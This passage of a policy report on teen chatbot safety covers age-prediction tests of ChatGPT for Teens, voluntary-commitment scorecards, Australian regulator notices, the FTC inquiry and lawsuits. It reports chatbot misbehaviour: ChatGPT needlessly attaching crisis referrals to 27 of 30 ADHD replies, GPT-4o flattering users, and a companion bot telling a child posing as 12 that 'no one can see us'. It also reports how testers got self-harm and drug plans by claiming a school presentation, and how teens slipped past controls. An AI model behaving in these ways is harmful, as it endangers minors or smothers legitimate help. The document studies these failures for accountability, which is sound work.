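To test age prediction, the institute's staff used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as much younger children. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

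OpenAI told Axios that it relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. A seven-day test therefore can't show that these accounts would never switch. A three-week test would have been much better because it would have covered the full prediction period. OpenAI said it adds some content protections while it decides, though they are weaker than those in the teen version. The institute saw no change in the safeguards during its test.

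OpenAI has a reason not to rely on one statement about age, since adults joke and write fiction. But its explanation means that a child who gives a false birth date could have weaker protection for two weeks, and perhaps for another two after opening a new account. Parents who saw ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old could also wrongly assume that the teen safeguards were on.

### Controls that teenagers can avoid

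The institute found that a teenager could leave Study Mode during parent-set Study Hours by deleting the word "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Axios that this was deliberate and that it had consulted teenagers and education experts. Its help page accurately describes what the setting does, but a parent could easily expect it to keep Study Mode locked on.

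Quiet Hours had a clearer fault, since a teenager could get around the block by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders seemed to depend on the length of a single chat. Testers who spread nearly 400 prompts over several chats in three-hour sessions saw no reminders.

### Whether the institute's funding matters

The institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI*. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly backed a proposed child-safety measure in California. There is little sign that OpenAI's support made the October rating more lenient.

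Comparisons between companies are a more reasonable concern. Tech Policy Press reported that Common Sense Media had earlier rated Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk" and ChatGPT "high risk." Claude also did well in MIRROR-Eval, so its rating may be deserved. However, Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, and alarming findings help that campaign.

The institute's counts and quoted replies deserve more weight than its labels. Under its rating system, a severe harm is an "unacceptable" risk unless it is unlikely, so a chatbot that fails occasionally and one that fails constantly can get the same rating. The institute's funding is not a reason to dismiss a result that other testers could reproduce. The institute let OpenAI review a draft for factual errors, which revealed the linking delay.

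### Earlier tests

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with researchers posing as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky activities but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury, according to the newspaper The Journal. If ChatGPT refused, the researchers could get the information by saying it was "for a presentation" or a friend, the radio station KPUG reported.

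The institute's testers tried a similar trick in 2026. Posing as a 13-year-old girl, they said they needed advice about cutting for a school project, then pretended to be asking about cooking. Across the institute's tests, ChatGPT generally did not provide self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. The chatbot had probably become better at refusing, but the two groups used different prompts, so the improvement can't be measured by comparing their results.

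Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported a similar pattern in November 2025, between those two tests. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content but still failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Meta objected that the testing took place before important updates, and another company said the assessment did not reflect safeguards such as parental notifications, according to Education Week (2025). The 2026 assessment tested those notifications in ChatGPT, and OpenAI again objected to the method.

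### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI's promise to end open-ended chats for under-18s should have been easier to keep. The company set a deadline of 25 November 2025 and a limit of two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). About 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. That is about 2 million people, not counting any minors the company mistook for adults.

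Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says the ban has been in force since that date, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of it. A thorough test would also have to measure how many teenagers get through with a false birth date. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's age checks as soon as it announced the ban.

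The ban may also not survive Character.AI's bankruptcy, which the company filed for in October 2026. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, that users could get around them, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). An auction of the company's assets was scheduled for 1 December (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026).

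### Better replies and less harm

All these tests measure what a chatbot or its alert system does. A better reply reduces harm only if it changes what happens next, for instance if a teenager calls the helpline and the person who answers can help.

If ChatGPT raised its referral rate from 74% to 95% among 1,000 teenagers in crisis, another 210 would see a resource. If one in 20 of them used it (an invented figure), about ten more teenagers would contact someone who might help. The improvement would be worth making, but the 21-point rise in the score would greatly overstate the reduction in harm. The effect could be larger if a calm, sensible reply also helped teenagers who never called anyone.

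Common Sense Media found in 2026 that 37% of children aged 9 to 17 had used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems, and that one in five young AI users thought it would be hard to go a month without it. These survey answers don't show whether AI left the children better or worse off. The four-week study by Chu and colleagues didn't measure how its participants fared either.

For ChatGPT for Teens, the most important outcomes appear to be unmeasured:

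- whether teenagers in crisis contact the services ChatGPT recommends
- whether an alert leads a parent to help, or makes an unsafe home worse
- whether the new rules make teenagers less dependent on ChatGPT
- whether fewer users harm themselves

OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, so it could have begun to answer some of these questions during the launch. If it had chosen at random which consenting teenagers got the features first, researchers could have compared their distress, sleep and contact with friends with those of the teenagers still waiting. Researchers would need a very large study to detect a change in self-harm because it is rare, but they could measure dependence and help-seeking with far fewer people.

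### What safeguards can cost

Safeguards can do harm if parents trust them too much. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, warned on launch day that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. A father might not ask his daughter how she is because he hasn't received an alert. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling parents, when they link accounts, what share of serious cases its alerts miss.

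Excessive caution has drawbacks too. The institute's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one. Teenagers who keep seeing irrelevant referrals may stop reading them. Stricter roleplay rules could also block harmless stories. In one scene that the institute counted as a failure, a father protected his daughter during a shooting at a carnival. Many teenagers could reasonably want to write about that.

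Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that teenagers may gravitate towards chatbots with fewer safeguards, citing the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual roleplay. That popularity doesn't show that safeguards drove users to these apps. But switching could be dangerous, since Replika did far worse than GPT-5.5 in MIRROR-Eval. Apps made for mental health are not necessarily safer. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports that, of five AI therapy apps tested, one of the most popular was rated an "unacceptable" risk.

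The institute's recommendation to keep teenagers off ChatGPT carries the same risk. A 14-year-old who loses access might talk to her mother instead, or she might download Replika. The recommendation would be much stronger with evidence about which is more common.

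## Scoring companies on their voluntary commitments

Companies have also made safety promises to governments, usually in groups. The best known are those that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, Character.AI and Replika are not among the 16 signatories.

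### Eight promises, few of them about users

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains the September 2023 version of the eight promises. Most of them do little for chatbot users.

| Commitment | Does it protect a chatbot user? |
|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangerous behaviour, with outside experts | Indirectly. The listed risks include weapons, hacking and bias, but not self-harm or emotional dependence |
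| 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | Indirectly. One company could warn others about a way around their safeguards |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Not at all, for someone using the company's own app |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Indirectly. "Unsafe behaviors" could include a dangerous reply to a teenager |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images | Not at all in a text chat, and the default voices of AI assistants are exempt |
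| 6. Publish models' abilities, limitations and suitable uses | Indirectly. A parent could learn what a chatbot is bad at |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks, and protect privacy and children | Directly, but with no detail on how |
| 8. Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | Not at all, apart from a promise to help citizens understand AI |

The commitments' only promise about children is the phrase "protecting children", in a list with four other aims. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the company's most advanced model at the time. They probably didn't cover the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because it changed the model's manner more than its abilities.

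### Turning the promises into scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 52%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

The researchers' rubric splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them independently judged every company on every indicator, which produced 480 pairs of judgements. The two agreed on 363, or 76%, which is about halfway between the agreement expected by chance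 and perfect agreement, and the whole team settled the rest.

Different versions of the paper give the overall average as 52%, 53% or 54%. The company scores it lists average 52.5%. One passage gives the average for model weights as 22.9% instead of 17%, but that average could not exceed 21%, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.

#### How the children's commitment was scored

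The seventh commitment was split into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams (the staff who handle harmful use), advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

One indicator required a company to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed this indicator but passed the other three, so it scored 75% on the commitment.

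"Protect children" was much harder to turn into a test. Wang and colleagues point out that a company could protect children by blocking sexual abuse material or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot, which are very different tasks, and the White House did not say which it meant. The researchers therefore gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that undermined them. For example, Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

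OpenAI's point for protecting children was based on evidence from 2024 or earlier, months before it introduced parental controls. Reuters' report that Meta's internal standards had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children came after the study's cut-off, and it would not have counted anyway because the researchers excluded leaks and journalism. This treats companies consistently, but it also means a company can't lose a point when a reporter discovers it doing the opposite of what it published.

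### Disclosure and protection

The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company may score low simply because it published little. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about their models. A company with excellent security could score zero on model weights because it disclosed nothing about its defences, and some secrecy there is sensible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had met each of the security indicators, so others could probably reveal more without helping thieves.

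High scores can mislead too. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because many of them made no models that produce either. Such a company could receive four points without taking any action, which adds 13 percentage points to its total.

OpenAI's total also doesn't show that it did worse on the sixth and seventh commitments, which affect users most directly. It met eight of their 11 indicators (73%), compared with 17 of the other 19 (89%). Two of the indicators it failed were reporting its model's limitations and the uses for which the model is suitable, both of which a parent would want to know when deciding whether a teenager should confide in ChatGPT.

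The scores can't show whether signing changed what a company did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%, but the researchers suspect that the earlier group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

### Anthropic's own account

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress, for example six months after making a set of commitments, and say what they did about each one and what they changed because of the commitments. Anthropic does part of this on its Transparency Hub, which it last updated in July 2026. The hub describes the company's practices and names the pledges each one relates to, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers or the child-safety principles of the nonprofit Thorn. Anthropic also keeps earlier editions, so readers can look for changes.

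Some entries are concrete. For example, Anthropic requires users of claude.ai to be at least 18. When it detects signs that a user is younger, it disables the account until the user verifies their age through Yoti, an outside company. It also runs classifiers for several kinds of danger to children, including imminent harm. Testers could check the age rule by posing as a 15-year-old, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT. The hub's description of the rule omits how many accounts Anthropic has disabled, how many of them belonged to adults and how many minors it misses.

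Other entries are vaguer. Anthropic lists risk assessment techniques that it "may employ", so readers can't tell which ones it used for a particular model. It also arranges the hub by subject rather than by the clauses of each pledge, so readers can easily see what it has done but can't easily tell which parts of a pledge it has left undone. An outside scorer who relied on this account would, like Wang and colleagues, be limited to evidence that the company chose.

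### What two wider indexes say about users

Two regularly published indexes cover AI companies more broadly. Most of their indicators concern topics such as training data, corporate governance and catastrophic risk, and only a few relate to people using a finished chatbot.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The topics they were least open about included how people use their main models after release and what effects those models have. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those that serve consumers. One likely reason is that a business customer, such as a bank, can demand information before it signs a contract, while someone downloading an app can only accept the terms.

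Anthropic disclosed at least as much as OpenAI on all but two indicators. One of those two matters to users because it covers whether a company explains how long it keeps data and when it deletes it. OpenAI earned that point and Anthropic did not.

The average score in this index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, because the researchers revised their indicators for 2025 and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. The change in ranking is harder to explain that way. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. OpenAI came top in the study of the White House commitments but near the bottom of this group in the 2025 index, even though the two studies share some authors and a similar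 method. The index covers many topics that the White House commitments don't.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside reviewers evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers graded only whole categories, so user privacy and how a company responds when its chatbot harms someone are graded together as part of "current harms". The "information sharing" category includes whether a company publishes its system prompts and a behaviour specification.

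| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Current harms, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B− |
| Google | 77% | C | B− |
| Meta | 67% | D− | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |

The reviewers considered lawsuits, including the Raine case, alleging that OpenAI's and Google's products had contributed to self-harm and deaths. They marked xAI down over reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of minors. But the category also covers benchmark scores and military contracts, so a company could improve its grade by turning down defence work without making its chatbot any safer for teenagers. Similarly, the information sharing category counts endorsing a statement against superintelligence as well as publishing a system prompt, though only the prompt helps outsiders check a chatbot.

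The institute added two indicators to its current harms category in 2026, one on major incidents and one on military use, so grades in that category are not directly comparable with those from the previous edition in December 2025. OpenAI's overall grade across all six categories fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's rose from D to D+. The institute concedes that it probably understates current harms, because psychosis and self-harm associated with AI are difficult to measure and compare across companies.

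Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This could make all the grades harsher, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic got a B− for current harms and xAI an F. The French company Mistral, which also failed, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose business customers can build in the safety controls they need. If so, users of a companion app built on such a model depend on the app's maker for those controls. None of the three scorecards covers Character.AI or Replika.

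### Seoul and Paris

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to write frameworks for managing severe risks. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The frameworks deal mainly with dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Google and Anthropic also cover manipulation, which is closer to the harm a companion-app user might face, but a company could follow its framework fully and still fail to detect that a teenage user is suicidal.

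Companies and governments signed another declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports a Canadian government list of six countries and ten companies, with Japan's Sakana AI as the tenth. Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI are on neither list.

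Developers who signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting the models down. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could probably keep that promise without changing anything. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on how much risk a model may pose, and it doesn't mention children or mental health. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

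The most promising part for chatbot users is an agreement to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could use the format to make the results of their suicide and self-harm tests comparable, but the text doesn't require them to include those tests.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can act on a promise much sooner than a legislature can pass a law, which is an advantage when children are already using the product. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, while many state chatbot laws came in 2026. But OpenAI acted under pressure from the lawsuit, so its speed is weak evidence of what companies do when nobody is suing them.

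Voluntary commitments also leave room to experiment. Companies have tried at least three ways of protecting minors: Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for them, OpenAI built a teen version, and Anthropic bars under-18s. If a law had passed in 2023, it might have forced all three to do the same thing before anyone knew what worked. The companies have largely wasted this opportunity so far, since nobody has published a comparison of how teenagers fared under each approach.

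A voluntary practice can later become the basis for law. The White House described its commitments as a step towards "a generative AI legal and policy regime", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Anthropic published a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In December 2025 it published a second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and kept the first for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Its experience with the voluntary policy presumably made compliance easier. Law can also influence voluntary practice. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached.

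### The case against

The most obvious problem is that the commitments are vague. The two scorers disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core reason. If researchers who have spent months on the text disagree this often about whether a company has kept its word, a parent has little chance of judging it. Clearer wording would fix much of this, as it would for behaviour specifications, so the problem counts more against these particular commitments than against voluntary commitments in general.

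The White House commitments also had no penalty for companies that broke them and no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. Apple met four of the 30 indicators and faced no consequences under the agreement, although it had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. A promise as vague as "protecting children" is also hard to prove false in court. Announcing commitments can still give the public the impression that the company has changed something.

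Competition creates the deepest problem. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to specified dangers. Some now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it revised its policy in February 2026 to reflect its "current understanding of AI". Companies should be able to correct early mistakes, and a careful company that pauses alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But a pledge that lapses when competitors don't follow it gives people little protection in a competitive market, where they need it most.

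Those pledges concern catastrophic risks, so they aren't direct evidence about crisis alerts or teen accounts. But chatbot companies face a similar temptation, because a firm that makes its companion chatbot less clingy may lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public checking. A model developer could promise to publish its self-harm results with and without its own app's system prompt, and a companion app could promise to publish how many minors its age checks miss. Neither promise would stop a company from backing out later. It would help if companies also promised to keep any safeguard for minors running for six months after announcing its removal, which would give parents time to move their children elsewhere and legislators time to object. Companies could bind any buyer, such as whoever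 acquires Character.AI's assets, to the same terms.

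## What regulators and courts have made companies disclose

Companies can leave awkward facts out of a voluntary report, but they have much less freedom when a regulator or court orders them to answer. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published what four companion-app companies had told it under such an order. Two of them, Chub AI and Nomi, admitted they had no staff dedicated to trust and safety.

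### The Australian notices

The Australian government's Basic Online Safety Expectations set out what online services should do to keep people safe. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the regulator can order a company to report on how it is meeting them, once or at regular intervals, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. A company that fails to comply could face court proceedings and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

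On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent one-off notices to Character.AI and three smaller companion apps, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September. They had to explain how they checked ages, enforced their terms of use, staffed their safety work, trained and tested their models, and filtered users' messages and the chatbots' replies.

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the answers:

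| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action against users below the minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Models red-teamed | All in use | All in use | Some | Some |
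| Confirmed user reports about self-harm, worldwide | 642 | 28 | No rule to enforce | 2 |

None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on users stating their own age, so the three that had a penalty for underage users could not reliably identify them.

Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The company had roughly 20 million monthly users, or one moderator for every 1.25 million people. Nomi said it had seven employees, who spent some of their time on safety. A company that small can reasonably lack a safety department, but its users are just as vulnerable as a larger company's.

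Some answers explain failures that outside testers could only observe. Character.AI said it directed users to help when their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm, and that in its under-18 version a classifier also checked the chatbot's replies. A message such as "I don't think I'll be here next week" would probably not match any term on such a list, so the user would get no referral.

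#### Answers that don't fit together

eSafety did not test any of the apps to verify what the companies told it, and some of its findings are hard to reconcile. It concluded that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm. But Chai also said that it switched such conversations to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Sending Chai a few test messages could have shown which account was closer to the truth.

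The findings on Nomi's replies contradict themselves more plainly, giving the share of Nomi's models with no tools to catch self-harm material as 17% in one place and 83% in another. The company's percentages all fit a total of six models, so either one or five lacked these tools. Even the correct figure wouldn't show how many conversations went unchecked, because one model may handle most of the chats.

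The regulator also asked for the error rate of each filtering tool. Chub AI had none, and Nomi said it had stopped recording them. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its monitoring did not produce an error rate, though it measured precision and recall.

Character.AI's measures are more useful than the error rate, which eSafety defined as the share of all predictions that were wrong. If 0.15% of users were at risk, a tool that never flagged anyone would miss all of them and still have an error rate of 0.15%. eSafety should have asked every company for precision and recall, and published the values.

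### What the companies told their users

Chub AI had the clearest mismatch between a company's answer and its public statements. It told eSafety that from July 2025 it had "completely blocked" adult-oriented and explicit companions for everyone in Australia. But Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted the content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN". A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, so Chub AI was telling people how to get around its own block.

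Chai's terms of use set a minimum age, but the company took no action against users it found to be younger. A parent reading those terms could easily have assumed that it would. Nomi told the regulator that it considered self-harm material unlawful or harmful, but its terms did not specifically prohibit using the app to generate instructions for suicide or self-harm.

Character.AI had publicly promised to end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. eSafety dates the change for Australian minors to early 2026 in its findings, but to 25 November elsewhere. The company may have removed chat first for users registered as minors and later for others identified by its new age checks, which could explain the two dates. If so, some children could have kept using open-ended chat for weeks after the deadline.

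### What changed afterwards

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026. By 8 March, Chai had ended free access in Australia and required a subscription to chat. Nomi added a hidden instruction for its companions to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm, and promised further age checks. Chub AI withdrew from the country.

eSafety welcomed these changes, but its notices probably don't deserve all the credit. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, 15 days before the regulator sent the notices, although earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted it. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was not limited to Australia. Chai's change came the day before new Australian codes took effect that require companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit material from children, either by not generating it or by checking ages.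 Breaching a direction to comply with them can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. A subscription is also a poor age check, since a teenager may be able to pay for one.

Publishing a company's bad answers doesn't always lead it to change. In July 2026 the regulator reported that many large platforms had declined to address serious gaps in their use of technology to detect sexual extortion, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026).

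### The US inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The recipients were Alphabet (Google's parent company), the maker of Character.AI, Instagram, Meta (Instagram's owner), OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose.

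The questions covered how the companies:

- make money from users' engagement
- process messages and generate replies
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after release
- reduce harm, particularly to children
- tell users and parents about features and risks
- enforce their own rules, including age limits
- use or share personal information from conversations

The orders asked for much more detail than companies usually publish. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the FTC demanded monthly figures on revenue, use and complaints for each age group, along with internal research, A/B tests (which compare two versions of a product) and business strategy documents. The companies had 45 days to respond. Investigators would need such records to check whether OpenAI follows its rule against optimising ChatGPT's replies for revenue or for time in the app that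 doesn't help users.

The public has seen none of these answers. In June 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that data was arriving and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year". He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, so this one would be quick. But chatbots change faster than that. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens eleven months after the orders, so answers given on the original schedule would not cover it.

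When the report appears, it may not name the company behind a bad result. PPC Land says the FTC will combine or anonymise confidential information from the responses. Such a report might be enough for legislators deciding whether the industry needs new rules, but parents choosing between Character.AI and ChatGPT would learn much less from it than from the Australian findings, which name each company.

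Ferguson wants to understand the market before taking enforcement action, and said the answers would help the FTC judge whether companies had misrepresented their products. Meador, a commissioner who voted for the study, wrote that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later investigations showed companies had broken the law.

The agency has since opened a separate investigation. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents. Anthropic was not part of the 2025 study.

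### What lawsuits can bring out

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. This can produce emails and test results that companies leave out of their system cards. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give internal Slack messages and emails to authors and news publishers suing it over copyright. OpenAI had argued that the messages and emails were confidential, but the judge found that most did not qualify as legal advice.

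In a user-safety case, similar messages could show whether managers knew about a dangerous fault before they released a model. The public learned of Meta's rules allowing romantic talk with children only through a leak, but a court could have ordered Meta to hand over the same document. However, a document given to the other side's lawyers generally becomes public only if someone files it openly with the court, uses it at trial or releases it.

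#### Allegations, documents and findings

So far, the public record of the user-safety suits against OpenAI consists mostly of each side's claims. For example, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, a suit over the death of a young man named Amaurie alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed meaningful safety testing. OpenAI's test records and launch approvals would be much better evidence, though a judge or jury would still have to decide what they prove.

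Another suit illustrates that outsiders may not know which internal systems to ask about. In April 2026 an anonymous woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Her complaint also refers to an internal OpenAI classifier for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and alleges that the company has never publicly disclosed it. If that is true, discovery could show which conversations the classifier flagged and what OpenAI's staff did about them.

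The complaint also alleges that OpenAI called her report of the man's behaviour "extremely serious and troubling", then did not restrict his account. The company's emails and account records could confirm or refute this fairly easily. Establishing whether ChatGPT made his delusions worse would be much harder.

A genuine document can also mislead. Both sides in the Raine case could be quoting the same transcripts accurately, so readers would need to see the surrounding messages to judge either account.

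#### Sealing and settlements

Courts have good reason to seal chat transcripts, which may contain the most private thoughts of someone who has died. But sealing an entire transcript also hides how the chatbot behaved. A court could often protect the person's privacy by removing names and unrelated personal details while leaving the relevant exchanges public.

Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and ordered key chatbot transcripts unsealed.

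A settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public or a jury reaches a verdict, and its terms are often confidential. A grieving family may have good reason to settle, especially if a trial is years away, but other parents may then never learn what the company knew. This is less likely when many families sue over the same product, as in the coordinated California cases against OpenAI, because one family's settlement doesn't end the others' suits.

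#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI faced several lawsuits from families who said their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. Its bankruptcy in October 2026 may make it harder for the families to get evidence, because a bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company.

But the bankruptcy has also forced Character.AI to disclose some of the reasons it ran short of cash. The company told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). This is the company's own explanation, not an admission that its chatbot harmed anyone.

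The filings also revealed that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November, had offered $10 million for a package that included the app, its models, the user accounts and the chats. Character.AI had chosen this bidder the day after it was formed. Brinsa explains in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to change hands without asking users again. Companies seem unlikely to volunteer any of this in a transparency report.

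According to Brinsa, one court filing includes a test in which a researcher pretended to be 12. The chatbot character, which gave its age as 21, told the researcher that "no one can see us". Including the exchange in a filing does not make it a court finding.

### How far to trust compelled answers

Compelled answers are especially useful for finding out what a company lacks. If Nomi had published nothing about its safety staff, an outside scorer could not have told whether it had no such staff or had chosen not to disclose them. A company questioned by a regulator must admit the gap, refuse to answer or lie. Refusing can bring penalties, and knowingly giving false information to a government agency is generally a crime in both Australia and the United States.

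Asking every company the same questions also makes comparisons fairer. The four companies questioned in Australia all reported on the same three months, so neither Character.AI nor Chai could pick a better quarter, and readers can compare their staffing fairly. But the notices went to only those four companies. About 8% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had ever used an AI companion, while 79% had used a companion or an assistant, so most children who used chatbots were probably using products the notices didn't cover.

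The answers were also partly out of date when eSafety published them, more than five months after the reporting period ended. By then, Character.AI had changed its age checks and its service for minors. Regular reports would at least show whether a company was improving.

The biggest weakness is that companies still report on themselves. A penalty for lying does little unless someone might discover the lie, and it does not prevent honest mistakes. In November 2026, Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work and called for regulators to have stronger powers to examine the systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

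Regulators could make better use of their existing powers by working with outside testers. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate) linked four pairs of parent and teenage ChatGPT accounts and waited at least a day before testing them. Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian ones received nothing. With only four pairs, the difference between countries could be due to chance.

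The testers could not tell why the North American parents heard nothing. A regulator with the power to demand records could give OpenAI the four account names and dates and require its internal logs for each. OpenAI would then have to account for specific events that the testers had already documented, which would be much harder to misstate or hide than a general description of how its alerts work.

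## Laws that require safeguards and audits

Logs showing that a company failed to send an alert help a family only if the company was legally responsible for sending it. Consumer-protection law penalizes companies for misleading claims, including voluntary ones. Newer chatbot laws require specific safeguards regardless of what the company has promised.

### How a voluntary promise can bind

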